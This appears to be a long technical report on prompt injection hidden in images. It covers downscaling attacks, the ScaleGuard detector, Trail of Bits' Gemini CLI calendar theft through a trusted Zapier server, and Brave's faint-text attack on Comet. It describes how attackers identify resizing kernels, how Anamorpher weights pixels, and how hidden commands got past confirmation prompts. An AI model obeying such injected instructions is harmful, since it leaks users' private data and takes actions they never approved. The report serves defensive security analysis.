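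People may notice the text even when the model does not. Zhao and colleagues claim only that models fail to report it at full size, not that people can't see it. Six people who transcribed the moderation images for Peng and colleagues scored 98.6 out of 100. The HC-Bench images were much harder for people to read, so the text can be hidden from them, but a user who glances at the screen has some chance of spotting it.

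### Checking for text that appears only at small sizes

Zhao and colleagues also propose a defence, ScaleGuard, which checks for text that appears only after downscaling. It has a model transcribe the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, one for each combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) and three downscaling kernels. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the 512-pixel version appears consistently in the smaller ones.

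The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 matched clean ones, then tested it on 70 of each. Without the defence, 43 of the 70 attacks succeeded (61.4%). With it, 17 of those 43 still succeeded, which lowered the attack success rate to 24.3%. ScaleGuard rejected 28 of the 70 attack images and none of the clean ones, though zero errors in 70 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

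An attacker who knew about the detector did somewhat better at avoiding it. Zhao and colleagues retrained the generator on eight images that had evaded ScaleGuard, then tested the new images on 40 unseen cases. The rejection rate fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. ScaleGuard still cut the ASR from 42.5% to 15.0%, but this was only one round of retraining, and a persistent attacker would run more rounds.

The choice of judge affected the results more than the defence did. The main judge in this experiment also gave credit for partial matches. Under a stricter judge that required the exact payload, the undefended ASR was 15.7% instead of 61.4%, and the ASR with ScaleGuard was 5.7%. Most of the apparent successes were therefore partial or approximate readings. A damaged command might still influence an agent, so the looser figure isn't necessarily wrong, but the stricter one better measures how often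 the whole instruction arrives. Both judges are language models, and the paper reports no comparison with human judgements.

ScaleGuard also needs ten model calls for each image, and a screenshot agent would have to run this check at every step. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay. Their clean images were generated scenes, so the false-alarm rate on real screenshots is unknown. Ordinary small print should not trigger the detector, because it is legible only in the large version. Misread interface text might trigger it if a model made the same mistake at several reduced sizes.

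Training a model to read coarse text at full size would avoid the extra calls. Peng and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B. A frozen copy of the model received the original image, a shrunken version and the correct transcript, and the model learned to match the copy's predictions when given only the original image. Its score on the moderation images rose from 26.5 to 88.6, and it read 44.6% of the HC-Bench words at full size, up from 1.8%. Its score on the DocVQA document questions fell from 95.9 to 93.0.

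A filter with this ability could flag a hidden payload before the agent received the image. The same ability would be a drawback in the agent's own model, which could then read the payload even in screenshots the harness had not shrunk.

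## Demonstrations against deployed products

Security researchers have also got deployed products to follow instructions hidden in images. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed images that looked harmless at full size but revealed readable instructions after a product shrank them. In October 2025 Brave, which makes a web browser, reported that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser obeyed text too faint for people to notice, in an attack that did not rely on resizing. These cases show that such attacks can work on real products, but neither company reported success rates. The scaling attack described in most detail used a file that the user uploaded, not a picture in an agent's screenshot.

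### A calendar leak through Gemini CLI

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* demonstrates data theft through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for using Gemini. The researchers used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools, to connect it to Zapier, which lets software act in a user's other accounts. The user then gave Gemini CLI an ordinary-looking image. When the system shrank the image, hidden instructions became legible and the model followed them. It used Zapier to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker.

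The email needed no approval because the researchers had applied the default configuration for Zapier's server, which marks the server as trusted in Gemini CLI's settings. Gemini CLI then runs every call to that server without asking the user. Downscaling the image made the payload legible, and the trust setting let the attack finish. With the setting off, the same image might have produced the same request, but the user could have refused it.

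The researchers also got the attack to work on Vertex AI Studio (Google's web console for developers), Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Five of the six affected products are Google's, so the list is limited evidence about other vendors. Trail of Bits says the problem extends far beyond these systems, but it doesn't name any other affected systems or any product on which the attack failed.

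The researchers had to match their images to each product's kernel and output size. To identify the kernel, they made test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges, and studied the distortions that shrinking caused.

An attack image can stop working when a vendor changes its resizing code or raises its image limit, even if the model is as easy to hijack as before. A tester whose old attack image fails against an updated product can't conclude that the vendor fixed anything.

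### The image the user checks

Vertex AI Studio's preview shows the full-size image, but the model receives a downscaled version. A user who checks the preview won't see the hidden instructions and may trust the file more as a result. Gemini CLI showed no preview. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, the attack is even less likely to be discovered when the user can't see the rescaled image.

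A thumbnail would not reliably help either. If the app made it with a different kernel or size, the thumbnail would probably look harmless too, perhaps with some speckle. A useful preview has to show the actual pixels of the delivered image.

App developers don't always have access to those pixels. If the model provider does the last resize on its own servers, the developer has to get the result back from the provider or reproduce the kernel exactly. Anthropic, for instance, publishes code for calculating a resized image's dimensions but not the kernel, so an app that relied on this code could show a preview of the right size that still lacked the hidden text. The developer can avoid this by shrinking the image below the provider's limit before sending it and showing the user that version.

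### What Anamorpher is for

Trail of Bits released an open-source tool called Anamorpher with the disclosure. It builds images for the nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic kernels and shows how they look after shrinking, through a graphical interface or from Python code. Developers can plug in their own resizing routine to check whether a harmless-looking picture could turn into text inside their product. Attackers can use it too, but they still have to work out which kernel the target uses.

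For bicubic resizing, Anamorpher relies on some original pixels counting much more than others. With OpenCV's bicubic method and a 4:1 reduction, each new pixel depends on 4 × 4 original pixels. The middle four have weights of about 0.35 each, and the other twelve have small weights, most slightly negative. Brightening only the middle four by 100 levels makes the new pixel about 141 levels brighter.

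The tool starts from a picture with large dark areas and brightens the pixels there that downscaling weights most heavily, so those areas turn red when the product shrinks the picture. It leaves the pixels behind the letters mostly unchanged, so the text comes out black on red. This fits Xiao and colleagues' observation that black text hidden in a white page is the worst case for an attacker.

Trail of Bits reports that the technique works best on bicubic resizing and also on some implementations of bilinear. It doesn't specify which implementations, but they are probably the ones without anti-aliasing.

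### Google's fixes and the Black Hat talk

The August post includes no reply from Google or Genspark. Two published fixes to Gemini CLI deal with how the program approves actions, and neither concerns images.

Google released the first update on 25 July 2025, shortly before the disclosure. It fixed a flaw that the security company Tracebit had reported on 27 June. According to SC Media, Tracebit had found that a prompt injection hidden in a licence file could make Gemini CLI run commands that sent sensitive settings to an outside server. The second update, in April 2026, tightened the program's rules on trusted folders and permitted tools, particularly for automated runs with no person present. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a security advisory, describes ways around the earlier rules that allowed attackers to run code remotely.

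These changes address the calendar attack only indirectly. They make it harder for injected text to trigger an action without permission, but they don't change the downscaled image the model receives or stop a user from marking a server as trusted.

Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* also describes broader protections for Gemini. One checks components such as files and emails, then blocks, filters or allows the response depending on how many it flags. A second reasoning step reviews responses that passed. Another layer blocks images from external addresses and redacts suspicious links, which closes a common route for stealing data. The calendar data left through an approved call to Zapier instead. Whether the first two layers would detect text that appears only after downscaling depends on whether they examine the original file or the image delivered to the model.

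The work was also on the programme of the Black Hat Europe security conference in December 2025. The abstract, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), announces unauthorised tool use on Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, whereas the August post describes tool use in detail only for Gemini CLI. Speakers write abstracts well before a conference, so this one is weak evidence that the products were still vulnerable in December. The talk also covered other processing steps that could reveal hidden instructions, such as audio changes and dithering, which imitates shades of colour with patterns of dots.

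### Faint text in Comet

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on the Comet browser that involves no scaling. They hid instructions in an image on a web page, as faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot of the page with Comet's assistant and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model then used the browser's tools to carry out the instructions.

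*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison's commentary on the report, describes the demonstration, in which the user asked only who the author was. The hidden text told the assistant to look up the email address in the user's Perplexity account and put it in a web address on another site, whose owner could then read it.

The choice of colours helps explain why software can read text that people miss. Chaikin and Sahib don't give exact values, but the standard web colours light blue and yellow have a contrast ratio of about 1.4, far below the 4.5 that Khodayari and colleagues used as the threshold for hidden text. The ratio measures brightness, which people rely on to see fine detail. An image file stores red, green and blue separately. Pure yellow has a blue value of 0 and light blue has 230 out of 255, so the letters are nearly as distinct in the blue channel as black text on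 white.

Downscaling would make this text even fainter, whereas a payload built with Anamorpher works only if the image is downscaled. JPEG compression could also weaken the faint text, because the format usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness.

Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text, but can't confirm it because Comet isn't open source. If they are right, the payload reached the model as ordinary text, so it had to be legible to the OCR software rather than to the model. Receiving it as text would also have made the model more likely to obey it. In the text-and-image comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed injected commands far more often in OCR transcripts than in page images.

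The same report shows that an attack on a browser agent may work even when the malicious instructions are visible. Fellou, another browser with an AI assistant, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones. When a user asked it only to open a page, it sent the page's content to its model, which followed instructions written there. Image resolution was irrelevant, and the attacker relied on the user not reading the page in time.

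Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet and was planning its own agent features, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. This may have affected which products it examined, but it doesn't undermine the demonstrations, which Brave published on video.

### Perplexity's response and later cases

Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Willison points out that the report doesn't make clear whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw by then.

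An earlier Comet flaw, which involved ordinary text on a web page, gives some reason for caution. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit thread, instructions in a post could make it read the user's email in another tab and collect an account recovery code. According to Willison, Perplexity tried to fix this, but Brave later confirmed that attackers could still get past the fixes.

Perplexity knew of the general problem before Comet's launch. It hired Trail of Bits to test the browser, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Trail of Bits traces the flaws to the assistant's failure to treat outside content as untrusted, as Brave did in the screenshot case. Perplexity has since published a blog post and a research paper on how it addressed the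 findings.

Researchers were still finding similar flaws in other products in 2026. In July, the Russian-language news report *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) described the security company DeepKeep's demonstration of InkJect, an attack in which an image that looked blank to people could make a model create an extra administrator account. Five days later, *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported that a harmless-looking image could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. Coding assistants are an attractive target because they often have access to passwords and can run commands.

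### One success and an unknown number of tries

A video of a working attack shows that the attack can succeed, but not how often. Even a success on the only attempt would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and neither Trail of Bits nor Brave says how many attempts it made. Researchers also choose the product, picture and wording that work best, which is reasonable for finding flaws but makes the published cases unrepresentative of an ordinary attacker's attempts.

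A low success rate could still matter. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who posts an image in public can reach many users with no extra work, while one who has to persuade a particular person to upload a file gets fewer tries.

*Chameleon* comes closest to measuring a success rate for one of the systems on Trail of Bits' list. It sent images of around 4,368 × 4,368 pixels to Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's public API, and reported that attacks without feedback from the model succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, far less often than its adaptive method. But it defines success broadly, and its timing figures are hard to reconcile. For the faster of its two search methods, it reports an average of 12.47 model calls per trial at 26 seconds each, which comes to more than five minutes, but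 an average of 127 seconds per successful attack. It also reports that this method needed 23.4 rounds on average, although each round should involve at least one call. Its success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often Trail of Bits' images would work.

An attack's effect depends on the user's configuration as well as the model. The calendar attack relied on a trusted server with access to both the calendar and email. A success rate measured with that setup would not apply to someone who uses Gemini CLI with no connected tools, because the same image could do much less there.

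### An uploaded file and a picture on a page

An uploaded file reaches the product with the attacker's pixels intact, and in the simplest case the product resizes it once. The browser, the harness and the provider may each resize a picture on a web page in turn.

Suppose a web page displays a picture 4,368 pixels wide at 600 CSS pixels, on a laptop with a device pixel ratio of 2. The browser shrinks the picture to 1,200 device pixels, a ratio of 3.6:1. If the harness then reduces the 2,880-pixel screenshot to 1,280, the picture arrives 533 pixels wide, an overall reduction of 8.2:1. That looks large enough for an attack, but the reduction happens in two stages with two kernels, and each causes a different problem for the attacker:

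- If the attacker builds the image for the browser's step, the hidden text also appears on the user's screen. It must then be large enough to survive the second reduction like any other text.
- If the attacker builds it for the harness's step, the browser must first draw every pixel unchanged. The attacker must also predict the picture's position on the screen.

This is easier for an attacker who runs the whole page, because the page's code can detect the window size and device pixel ratio, so they can plan for a particular screen. An advertiser or forum user whose picture appears on someone else's page usually can't do that.

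The closest published test is the web-agent study by Zhao and colleagues, in which each page contained one image with text hidden in its coarse shapes. The study reports no comparison of display sizes, so it can't show how the browser's resizing affects the attack. Agents rarely acted for the attacker, and with the study's own images, they did so only in runs where they had explicitly reported the hidden instruction. Agents that hadn't read the text could have acted for the attacker only through chance clicks, so this pattern is some evidence that reading it mattered, though it probably rests on only about a dozen runs for each model.

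Xiao and colleagues tested browser downscaling in 2019 by displaying attack images at reduced size, but no agent read the screen. There appears to be no published test of the whole chain, in which a browser shrinks a picture, a harness captures the result and an agent acts on it. The Comet case involved a real page and a real screenshot, but the text was present at every size, so the attack did not depend on downscaling.

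A screenshot agent that downloads a picture and opens the file with an image tool receives the original pixels, just as if the user had uploaded it. An agent that looks safe from scaling attacks could therefore become exposed when its developer adds a file viewer.

### Upload limits, previews and confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling them. This removes the step the attack depends on, so nobody has to detect the attack. It is less convenient, though, because a 12-megapixel phone photograph (4,032 × 3,024 pixels) exceeds the limits of current Claude models. If an app shrinks the photograph on the phone before uploading it, the vulnerability moves to that step. An upload limit also doesn't protect against faint text, which might even be easier to read in an image that hasn't been shrunk.

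Researchers disagree about which kernel to use when a product must shrink images. Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging, while Trail of Bits argues that looking for the least vulnerable algorithm isn't a robust approach, because attacks aren't limited to the three kernels its tool handles. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* supports Trail of Bits' view. It attacked the resizing step, its defences and the model behind it together, and found most existing scaling defences ineffective. Zhao and colleagues' images also survived area averaging. Still, area averaging forces attackers who use Anamorpher's approach to make visible changes, so developers lose little by adopting it alongside other protections.

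The second recommendation is to show the user the image the model receives, even in command-line tools and APIs. A user who saw black text on a red background in what should have been a landscape photograph would probably stop. But this only works if someone looks, and people use agents so that they don't have to watch. It would also have failed in the Comet case, where the user could look at the screenshot and miss the text. Displaying a transcript of any text the model finds in the image would cover both cases, but this adds a reading step that can introduce errors.

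Trail of Bits' third recommendation is secure design, which it calls the strongest defence. It argues that text in an image should never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. This works whether the instruction arrives through scaling, faint colours or plain text, and it would have interrupted the calendar theft before any data was sent.

Asking users to confirm commands protects them only if the request shows what will run. In the Gemini CLI flaw that Tracebit found, the injected command began with a harmless search that the user was likely to "always allow". After a long run of spaces came harmful commands, which Gemini CLI executed without showing them in its output, so the user never knowingly approved them. Similarly, a user of Vertex AI Studio sees a different image from the one the model receives. People who see frequent requests also learn to click through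 them, and permanently allowing a command removes the check for later attacks.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating agent browsing from ordinary browsing, and letting the assistant open websites or read email only when the user explicitly asks. Applied strictly, this would have stopped the Comet attack, because a question about a picture's author doesn't require access to the account page. The rule protects less when the user's task, such as replying to emails, needs the same tools as the attack.

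The action selector pattern, which the Black Hat abstract mentions, restricts the model to a fixed list of actions, so an attacker could trigger only those. None of these tool controls helps when the harm is in the answer itself, for example when hidden text makes an assistant misreport a document's contents, because there is no tool call for the user to refuse.
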